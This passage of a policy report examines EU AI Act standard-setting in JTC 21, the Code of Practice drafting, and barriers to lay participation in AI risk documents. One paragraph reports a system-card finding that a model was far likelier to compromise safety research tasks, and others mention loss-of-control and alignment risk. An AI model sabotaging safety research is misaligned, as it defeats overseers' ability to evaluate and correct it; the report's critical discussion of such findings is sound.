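A committee can avoid the problem by standardising a procedure. The employer's supplier might have to measure the two shortlisting rates, record the gap and take steps to reduce it, without having to reach a particular figure. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company could complete every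 required step and comply with the law while the harm remained.

The committee also argued at length about the word "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, treats risk as risk to an organisation. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejects a disabled applicant, this covers the company's risk of a fine or a lost customer, but not the applicant's loss of a job. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The expert said nobody had challenged it at the international level until JTC 21 had to consider it as a basis for law.

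According to the same expert, a Microsoft employee had edited the international standard, and big American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it. The dispute delayed work on a European standard for quality management by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable, partly because of how that standard treated risk. Anyone who has applied for a job could discuss, without mathematical training, whose risk a standard should cover, but the argument took place in closed meetings.

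### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people identified as members in other people's posts or in conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

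The European Commission seems to say that industry no longer supplies most of the committee's experts. In its February 2026 reply, it cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. It also states that it holds no official statistics. A year earlier, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

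Both counts could be accurate. The Commission had put the committee at more than 200 experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57. If the total was exactly 200, most members would come from outside industry as long as no more than 21 of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think its method was biased. But consultants advertise their work on LinkedIn to win business, and civil servants have less reason to, so consultants may be overrepresented among the members it found.

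How consultants are classified could reverse the result, even without any missing members. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with industry, but if self-employed consultants could tick "independent" in the questionnaire, the Commission may have counted some of the same people outside industry. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry category would cut industry's share of the 143 from 55% to 38%. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Some consultants may be independent, but they don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so outsiders can't tell which.

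The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a personal login, so the public can't check how many members replied or how the questionnaire defined the groups. The Commission's summary merges groups with different interests. A committee with more than half its seats held by professors and civil servants could have almost nobody who speaks for disabled jobseekers. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, civil society would still have only about one seat in eleven.

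Even a complete list of members wouldn't measure influence, because the national bodies hold the votes. Industry has a clearer majority on the AI committees of the national bodies that publish their membership. Of the 52 people on the Dutch committee, 30 came from industry. In France, industry had more than half the places and civil society had 4%. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. These figures come from published lists, so they are firmer evidence than the LinkedIn search, though they cover only three countries.

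A multinational can join several national bodies through its branches in different countries. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to support the same view, who all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. These employees had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but a delegation leader has the time and standing to influence that position beforehand.

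Most members of a national committee may do very little. An officer of one such body told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. One well-prepared expert from the disability charity could therefore have more influence than her share of the seats suggests, if the charity could afford to keep her there.

### The cost of a seat

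Before the Act became law, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, published *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which examined the obstacles civil society faces. It found that many groups lack the time, money and specialist knowledge to take part, that newcomers struggle to understand the process, and that industry dominates it.

People inside JTC 21 described much the same problems to Corporate Europe Observatory almost two years later. One non-profit expert had waited nine months to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending meetings and gathering her members' views was a full-time job. Participants usually pay for their own travel, and national bodies charge membership fees. The fee is trivial for Microsoft, but the disability charity might have to take it from the money it uses to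 help people find work.

The EU pays four organisations to take part in standard-setting on behalf of groups that would otherwise be short of money. The European Commission gives their average yearly grants:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
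| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

This funding covers every kind of standard, so only part of it can go to AI. The small-business body receives four and a half times as much as the trade unions. Its members may well need help against multinationals, but some sell AI systems, so their interests on questions such as the cost of testing for bias could be closer to Microsoft's than to a jobseeker's.

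None of the four categories in EU standardisation law (small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers) covers fundamental rights. The law dates from 2012, when standards dealt with product safety. A disabled jobseeker is partly a worker and partly a consumer, but ETUC and ANEC, which represent those groups, have many other issues to cover. Several groups concerned with rights take part anyway, such as the children's charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The Commission has also funded some activities to help civil society participate.

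Funding has still given these organisations some influence. ETUC leads JTC 21's inclusiveness group, ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. But they have no vote, so they depend on national bodies to keep those improvements.

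### The case for industry expertise

The European Commission argues that industry should have a central role in writing the standards because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes detailed knowledge of how AI products work, and because private companies will be the standards' main users. This is a strong argument for including companies. For example, a standard would protect nobody if it required hiring software to explain every decision in a way no existing system could, and the engineers who build such software would probably notice the problem first.

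Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and openness. The Commission replied that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but the Commission could ask for disclosure without excluding anyone. A Microsoft engineer could still write standards, and the public would know that she worked for Microsoft. The French, British and Dutch lists suggest that this is practical.

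The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing drafts could reduce their sales, but it's less clear how publishing the names of members' employers would.

The work also needs expertise beyond AI products. Engineers know whether software can calculate a shortlisting rate for disabled applicants. Discrimination lawyers know how a court would view the result, and disabled people know which questions on an application form tend to put them at a disadvantage. The Commission itself referred to the need for expertise in fundamental rights in its request to CEN and CENELEC. But in arguing for industry's central role, it doesn't say how much weight such knowledge should carry.

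### A smaller group and a skipped vote

JTC 21 fell badly behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small drafting group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the result of the enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

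The last change matters most for the disability charity. Even if it found a serious flaw during the enquiry and the committee agreed, companies that followed the flawed first version would still be presumed compliant. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), developing a European standard takes about six years on average. A revision may well be quicker, especially as JTC 21 promised to start on it immediately after publication, but software could screen a great many job applications in the meantime.

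CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations. They also faced a deadline, since the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and companies needed to know how to comply. A small group can finish a text faster than a committee of 200, and without a standard, companies would have had to interpret the Act themselves.

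In July 2026, an amendment to the Act postponed the deadline for the rules on uses such as recruitment to December 2027, and for those on AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators did this partly because the standards were late. The extra sixteen months for recruitment software weakened the case for putting off the public's comments.

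On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, the first standard for the Act to complete the process, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The dispute over the definition of risk had delayed this standard, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following it will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which deals with how a provider organises its procedures. The standard gives no such presumption for the Act's separate requirements on data and bias.

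### Secrecy, prices and the Ombudsman

Even people who know JTC 21 exists have trouble finding out what it is doing. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the organisations involved, and participants may not reveal the names or employers of others at a meeting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the inclusiveness group produces for outsiders, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

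Standards bodies also usually sell their finished standards. A company can treat the price as a small business expense. The charity would have to pay to find out what the law expects of hiring software in practice, and might have to buy other standards that the first one refers to.

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement after the Commission refused to give them four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people's interest in reading the law overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests.

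The European Commission accepts that the ruling requires it to disclose standards that form part of EU law. But it argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It says publishing those would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. On this reading, the charity gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, when it was too late to change that version.

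The Commission's reading may be legally correct. The court had to decide only about finished standards, and Anjinho observed in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. But the Commission's position is odd as a principle for making rules, since few people would accept a parliament publishing a bill only after passing it. The public enquiry makes the standards process more open than that, but the charity still can't learn from it which alternatives the drafters rejected or who opposed those alternatives.

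Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It had asked the Commission in May for the working group's minutes and the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied in late August that it didn't hold them. The platform where CEN and CENELEC keep such documents shows only which national body appointed each expert. So the Commission, which has to monitor the committee in detail, couldn't tell from the official record how many of the committee's members worked for the companies the Commission regulates.

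Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. By April 2026, she was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include different groups. She was still concerned about transparency, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to get more transparency from the organisations writing the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, and her request came more than five weeks after the Commission had cited the first standard.

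New legislation might achieve more. The Commission proposed a Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026 that would increase transparency and make certain standards free to read, according to Eversheds Sutherland. It would also cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. Greater speed could conflict with greater transparency, because the October 2025 decision saved time partly by postponing the response to public comments. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

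### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took less than a year to write, from autumn 2024 to its publication in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of these models, appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In JTC 21, by contrast, company employees can write drafts.

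Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part in drafting the Code, and the Commission received 430 submissions before the work started. But Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the AI Office invited model providers and national authorities to help draw up the Code, while everyone else had a supporting role. Providers also attended workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs without other stakeholders present.

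The value of those workshops depends partly on how many people attend. If speaking time were divided equally, each person in a two-hour meeting with 1,000 participants would get about seven seconds, while each company in a two-hour workshop with 20 companies would get six minutes. Written comments reduce this disadvantage, but someone who only writes can't answer when a chair asks whether a measure would work.

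Corporate Europe Observatory called the process at least as friendly to industry as the standards committee. It repeated the complaint with the German group LobbyControl in *Coded for privileged access* (2025), which argued that the providers' workshops had helped big technology companies weaken the Code. The Commission explained the procedure by saying that providers were the Code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. When it published the final Code, the Commission emphasised that independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

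The Commission's point about the addressees is reasonable, because the chairs needed to know whether a test was feasible and only a few companies had trained models of this kind. Minutes also give outsiders more information than JTC 21 does. But a nurse or a discrimination lawyer can read them only after the meeting, and so can't question a company's statements as they are made. The number of stakeholders doesn't answer the critics' complaint either, which was that a few stakeholders had better access than the rest.

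The Code compares more favourably with JTC 21 than Corporate Europe Observatory allows. The Commission published successive drafts, so anyone could see what had changed and object before the text was final. The biggest change for the public was to the risks that every company would have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, left it out of the main list and put risks to fundamental rights among those that companies could consider.

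Civil society groups objected that companies could now ignore these risks. The final Code partly addressed this objection. Companies that sign it must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but there are only four risks they must always assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that examines discrimination and concludes that it isn't a systemic risk of its model doesn't have to assess it further.

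There are technical reasons for a short list, since discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and the Act's high-risk rules cover many of those uses. But those rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest, and JTC 21 writes the standards for them. If a general-purpose model unfairly disadvantages a disabled jobseeker, the Code could leave her problem to standards that require only a procedure.

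Companies also had influence outside the workshops, because they could refuse to sign the Code. Signing is voluntary, so the drafters needed a text that companies would accept, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Civil society groups could threaten to criticise the Code, but they had no signatures to withhold. The companies' bargaining power has limits, because those that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

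Objections to the Code continued after it was finalised. The Ombudsman looked into possible gaps between the Act and a code of practice, including on energy consumption reporting (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). When Ombudsman Anjinho closed her inquiry into general-purpose models and energy use in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

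The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. If the Commission later asked them for standards on general-purpose models too, their current confidentiality rules would apply. Outsiders would then not have successive public drafts like those that let them notice when discrimination disappeared from the Code's main list.

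## Language, numbers and other barriers to access

Anyone could download the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, but putting a document online only helps people who can understand it and have time to read it. A nurse in Kraków who wanted to comment on how AI companies estimate the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, might give up because of the document's vocabulary, probabilities, length or language, or because of the deadline.

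### What jargon does to readers

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read three short paragraphs online about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read the same information in everyday words. For example, the surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon version, while in the plain version its programming made its movements more precise and less shaky (Ohio State University, *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, 2020).

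Participants rated how easy the text was to read on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. The researchers also let half the participants see definitions by moving the mouse over underlined terms. This made no difference to how easy the text felt, but the people who could see the definitions supported the technologies slightly more. People who found the text harder tended to argue with it more, see the technologies as riskier and support them less.

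A second paper by Hillary Shulman and the same team, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), examines how jargon affects people's willingness to engage with science. According to Ohio State University, participants who had read jargon were less interested in science afterwards and felt less qualified to join discussions about it. Again, defining the jargon didn't help. Shulman thinks difficult words make readers feel they don't belong. If she is right, the nurse might decide that a debate about hospital cyberattacks isn't for her, however well she knows hospitals.

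This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Both papers used the same 650 people, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The sample wasn't representative of Americans, and Bullock and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the paragraphs. Some participants may never have moved the mouse over a definition. People who tell a researcher they feel unqualified may also still attend a public hearing.

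AI companies explain some of their terms but not others. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the executive summary explains that the label "CB-1" concerns making weapons that already exist. But it also reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development, without explaining the phrase. This means roughly that AI hasn't doubled the speed of Anthropic's research for any length of time. A specialist would know that this matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make later systems dangerous sooner, but a lay reader wouldn't learn that from a definition of each word.

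### Percentages, counts and phrases

Suppose a company estimates a 0.1% chance (one in 1,000) each year that criminals will use its system to shut down a national hospital network. Over ten years, the chance of at least one shutdown is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Over a 40-year nursing career, it is nearly 4%, or about one in 25.

All these figures describe the same yearly risk, but 0.1% sounds negligible and one in 25 doesn't. The figures for longer periods are also accurate only if the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for AI because companies replace their systems so often. A company would probably prefer to publish the yearly figure, and its critics would probably prefer the figure for a whole career. It is harder to sway readers with either figure if they can convert one into the other.

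People also make fewer mistakes with some number formats than with others. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students problems such as estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when they used counts of people.

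An AI safeguard raises the same kind of problem. Suppose 0.1% of users want help with a biological weapon, and a filter flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Only about 8% of flagged users are dangerous, though most people would guess from these percentages that a flagged user probably is. Out of 100,000 users, 100 want a weapon, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so 90 of the 1,089 flagged users are dangerous. A biology teacher whose questions the filter keeps blocking could follow these counts without any training in probability, and could use them to argue that the filter catches too many innocent people.

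Counts can also mislead. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that killed 24.14 out of every 100, although the second was nearly twice as deadly. Counts also work better for mammograms than for catastrophes, because there are many women to count but only one hospital network. To understand "one in 1,000 a year", readers have to imagine 1,000 copies of the same year, and some people may think it means that the attack is 1,000 years away.

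Words such as "unlikely" avoid arithmetic but are much easier to misunderstand than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a probability of up to 33%, and "very unlikely" as up to 10%. A 0.1% risk and a 30% risk are therefore both "unlikely", although the second is 300 times larger. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to say what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so the volunteers overestimated the chance of "very unlikely" events and underestimated the chance of "very likely" ones.

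*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". AI companies could easily do the same.

The EU's Code accepts estimates in words alone, but these can be hard to interpret and compare. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) originally described alignment risk, the danger that the AI system itself acts against people's interests, as "low". Sixteen days later, the company corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. The mistake had made the system look more dangerous, so it wasn't self-serving. But the summary gave no number for either phrase, so readers couldn't tell how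 much the correction mattered. In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Someone who had read only the two summaries couldn't tell whether the risk had grown since June.

### How long and how hard the documents are

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new AI model, describing its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) warned that technical reports of more than 50 pages might be inaccessible to non-technical readers. Anthropic's cards are now several times that length. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had 212 pages, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). Two cards in April had 244 and 232 pages, according to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026). The June card had 319, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in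 *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

If a page averages 300 words, the June card has about 96,000 words, as many as a full-length novel. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take more than six and a half hours, not counting time spent studying the charts. The Code's chapter on safety and security is much shorter, at about 40 pages, and companies' safety frameworks are usually no longer than that.

Mowshowitz writes long reviews of these cards and finds the cards' length useful. In his review of OpenAI's card, *GPT 5.5*, he complained that its much shorter documentation seemed "stingy" next to Anthropic's. He copes with the length by skipping whatever hasn't changed much since the previous card. A first-time reader can't do this, because she doesn't know what the previous card contained. Long documents therefore favour people who have already read several.

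Experience doesn't remove every barrier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reviewed a later Anthropic card and agreed that the model hadn't reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but he wanted to know what test result would have triggered it. If he can't tell after reading so many cards, the nurse's lack of training is not the main obstacle.

No published study seems to have measured the reading level of system cards, safety frameworks or the Code. The best comparison is *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 101 statements by government bodies about how they use AI. Australian policy requires these statements to be in plain language. Their median length is 498 words, so most people could read one in a couple of minutes.

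But a shorter document isn't necessarily easier to read. The median statement had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 14.16, which corresponds to about two years of university. The app privacy policies that Pan and colleagues used as a comparison had almost the same grade, though they were nearly nine times as long. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of research, puts the average American adult at a seventh-grade reading level.

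Pan and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5 check the statements against four of the government's rules on plain language. Only 5% met the rule on jargon, and none met the rule on simple words. The second result may be too harsh, because the words that failed included "prepare" and "assess", which most adults know. A researcher checked the model's judgements on only ten statements. Other public documents from the same departments did only slightly better, so the difficulty probably comes more from how civil servants write than from AI.

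All 101 statements discussed compliance with regulations, but only 41 defined AI. Someone could read a statement and learn which policies a department follows without finding out which of its software counts as AI.

### What a reading formula misses

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on just two averages:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In the June card, Anthropic summarised in two sentences whether its model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The sentences contain 60 words and about 110 syllables, which gives a reading grade of nearly 18, or postgraduate level. They may be the most important sentences in the card for most of the public, though they can't represent all 319 pages.

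If an editor split the same 60 words into five sentences, the grade would fall to about 11. The passage would still refer to "threat actors" and how much the system could "uplift" them. Both terms are short, so the formula counts them as easy, but a reader has to know that "uplift" here means making someone better at causing harm. *AegisShield* (2025), which used the formula to assess AI-written descriptions of cyber threats, warns that it doesn't capture technical depth or nuance.

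The formula also doesn't measure whether information is missing. "The risk is very low" gets an excellent score, although it omits the probability, the time period and the consequences. A regulator that required companies to reach a certain grade could easily get more sentences like that. It would learn more by giving nurses a company's summary and asking them what the company had assumed.

### Deadlines, languages, travel and disability

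The EU published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 and gave participants until 28 November to comment. They had 27 days for the second draft, including Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. A large company can assign the draft to a lawyer and an engineer the same afternoon. A nurses' union whose committee meets once a month might not be able to discuss the text before the first deadline. Its members would also have to read the draft in their free time, while the company's staff would read it as part of their jobs.

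The drafters had little choice, because the AI Act required the Code to be ready by May 2025. Canada's government had no such constraint when it held a "national sprint" in October 2025, giving the public a month to comment on its next AI strategy. Civil society groups objected that this was too short and organised their own consultation. Short deadlines increase the advantage of specialists, who can comment on a draft without first having to learn the subject.

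The drafts of the Code were also in English, although the EU has 24 official languages. In the 2024 Eurobarometer survey on languages, about 47% of Europeans said they could hold a conversation in English as a foreign language. Probably far fewer could dispute a technical definition in it. More than a decade ago, after a complaint from Spain about a consultation on taxing banks, the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for consulting the public only in English.

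Machine translation has made this problem much smaller. The nurse in Kraków can have a Polish version of the whole Code within minutes. But the translation will be least reliable for words that AI specialists use in an unusual sense. The software might translate "uplift" as something like encouragement, and the nurse would notice the mistake only if she already knew the field. If she replied in Polish, the drafters could miss similar mistakes in the translation of her reply.

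India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, after earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. New Delhi was easier to reach for people in South Asia, but not much cheaper for people from poorer countries elsewhere. A nurse from Nairobi who wanted to attend the Geneva session would have needed a Schengen visa, which costs €90 and requires proof that she could pay for her stay. With flights and a hotel, the trip might have cost her union $2,000.

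Visa refusals can keep out people who could afford to attend. In 2019, Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who wanted to attend a workshop in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They already had the specialist knowledge, so plainer language would not have helped them. Attendance figures don't show how many people are kept away by costs or visa refusals, because those people never register. Video links help with public speeches, but much less with the informal conversations where delegates often settle the wording.

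Disabled people may face additional barriers at each stage. A screen reader can't convey a chart to a blind person unless somebody has written a description of it. A deaf participant may need an interpreter who knows the signs for technical terms or can agree them with her beforehand, and two weeks is a short time to find one. People with learning disabilities may need an Easy Read version, which uses short sentences and pictures. Somebody has to write and test it before the response period begins.

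The UN disability convention requires governments to consult disabled people closely about decisions that concern them. Respectful wording is the easiest part of this duty. All 101 statements in Pan and colleagues' study passed the test of inclusive language, including those that failed the test of simple words. A reader with a learning disability would have found nothing offensive in those statements but might not have understood them.

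### Plain-language versions

A version of a risk model that anyone can read may still omit details that people need to challenge it. If the company in the hospital example wrote "We expect our system to lead to one more attack a year that shuts down a hospital", the sentence would be clear but would leave out the two-day recovery time that nurses could dispute. A technical table that was harder to read but included the line "mean recovery time: 48 hours" might be more useful to them.

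A better summary would state that assumption and how much the result depends on it, which takes a sentence or two and no extra jargon. But the writer has to know which assumptions matter most, so the summary requires both a good editor and someone who understands the risk model.

The executive summary of Anthropic's June card was plainer than the rest, but it left out an important result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this finding in the full card, but in the summary it described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to its predecessor's.

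Simula's researchers concluded that the card reported such setbacks without emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline, and found similar practices at OpenAI. The criticism isn't entirely fair, since Anthropic's summary did mention one of their examples, the model's handling of users at risk of self-harm. But a member of the public who read only those two pages would have missed the result that worried the reviewers most.

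Plain language can also make readers less critical. In the experiment by Bullock and colleagues, people who found the text easier resisted its message less and saw the technologies as less risky. The researchers considered this a benefit because they wanted to help scientists win public support. It is a drawback if a company is describing its own product. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) describes a related danger, the *easiness effect*, in which readers of simple texts overestimate how well they understand the subject.

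Because readers may trust a plain version too much, someone other than the company should write it, or at least check it. That risk isn't a good reason to keep the jargon, which puts many people off entirely. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns companies' documents into trading cards and invites visitors to look for gaps in what each company reports. A trading card has room for very few assumptions, but it could show people which companies to ask about their assumptions.

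### Summaries written by AI

People can now ask a chatbot to summarise a system card in any language and at any level of difficulty. This could remove several barriers if the summary is accurate. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts.

They looked for three ways a summary can go further than its source. It can drop a number, so that a result about some of the people in a study becomes a claim about everyone. It can move from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" in one trial becomes "the drug reduces pain". It can also turn a finding into advice. A summary of an AI risk assessment might change "three of the 40 beginners we tested completed the attack with the system's help" to "the system gives beginners little help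 with attacks", and the nurse would no longer know that the company had tested only 40 people.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times higher in the AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If 20% of the expert summaries contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times higher would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, rather than 97%.

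Asking chatbots for accuracy mostly led them to generalise more. When ChatGPT-4o summarised 100 medical abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained broad generalisations, compared with 20 of the originals. When the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80, and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. So the nurse's choice of chatbot could matter more than how carefully she worded her request.

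These figures probably overstate the harm, because the study counted every broader claim, including those that the evidence might support, such as "The drug reduces pain" after a large trial. All ten models were also more than 18 months old by October 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may remain.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a later study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered news instead of science. Journalists checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was missing, misleading or wrong sources. Such mistakes would be especially damaging to someone who wants to challenge a company, because she needs to know exactly where it made a claim.

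The nurse might do better to ask the chatbot for every page of the document that discusses how long hospitals take to recover, then read those pages herself. It might miss some, but she would be checking the company's own words, and it would take her less than six and a half hours.

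## Opening risk modelling to people without specialist training

Even a clear summary reaches the nurse after the modellers have chosen the scenarios, the unit of harm and the assumptions. To influence those choices, she would have to take part while the modellers are making them. Regulators and researchers have tried this for decades with floods, pollution and nuclear waste, and some of their methods would suit parts of an AI risk model.

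### Discussion before the analysis is finished

American agencies used to treat explaining a risk as a step that came after scientists had measured it. In 1996, the US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* argued against this. The committee behind the report was originally given its task on the assumption that agencies needed a better way to translate science for decision-makers, but it concluded that the people who would bear a risk should also help decide what scientists study.

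It called this approach *analytic-deliberative*. The chapter *Deliberation* defines analysis as the use of rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation determines what the analysts study, and their results then change the discussion, which may lead them to study something else.

A study of the pollutant dioxin shows what can go wrong without early discussion. In 1994, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin's dangers, mainly to settle how strongly it causes cancer. Officials would use the answer for decisions such as where to put a waste incinerator. But the chapter *The Idea of Risk Characterization* points out that the neighbours might care more about other chemicals, house prices, or the fairness of adding another toxic site to a town that already had several, and a better cancer estimate wouldn't help with any of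 these.

People in East Liverpool, Ohio, argued about a hazardous waste incinerator for over a decade. Analysts eventually added some of the residents' concerns to their assessments, such as the dangers of transporting waste and starting up the plant. But they never addressed the concern that by the time of the final test burns, the owners would have invested so much that the government couldn't refuse permission, whatever the results. People have the same reason to be suspicious when an AI company assesses a system only after paying to train it.

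Early discussion can also change the options. Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves by-products that can cause cancer, and the EPA had described the problem as a trade-off between the two risks. When it brought interest groups together to negotiate a rule, some asked whether water suppliers could instead remove the natural compounds that chlorine reacts with. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* recounts that 23 specialists presented evidence to the negotiators, and that new data suggested protecting the water's sources would help but wouldn't be enough. Although the negotiators never agreed on how to define the problem, they did agree on criteria for a good solution, including health, fairness and cost. They proposed both a limit on by-products and a rule to prevent them, a result nobody had expected at the start.

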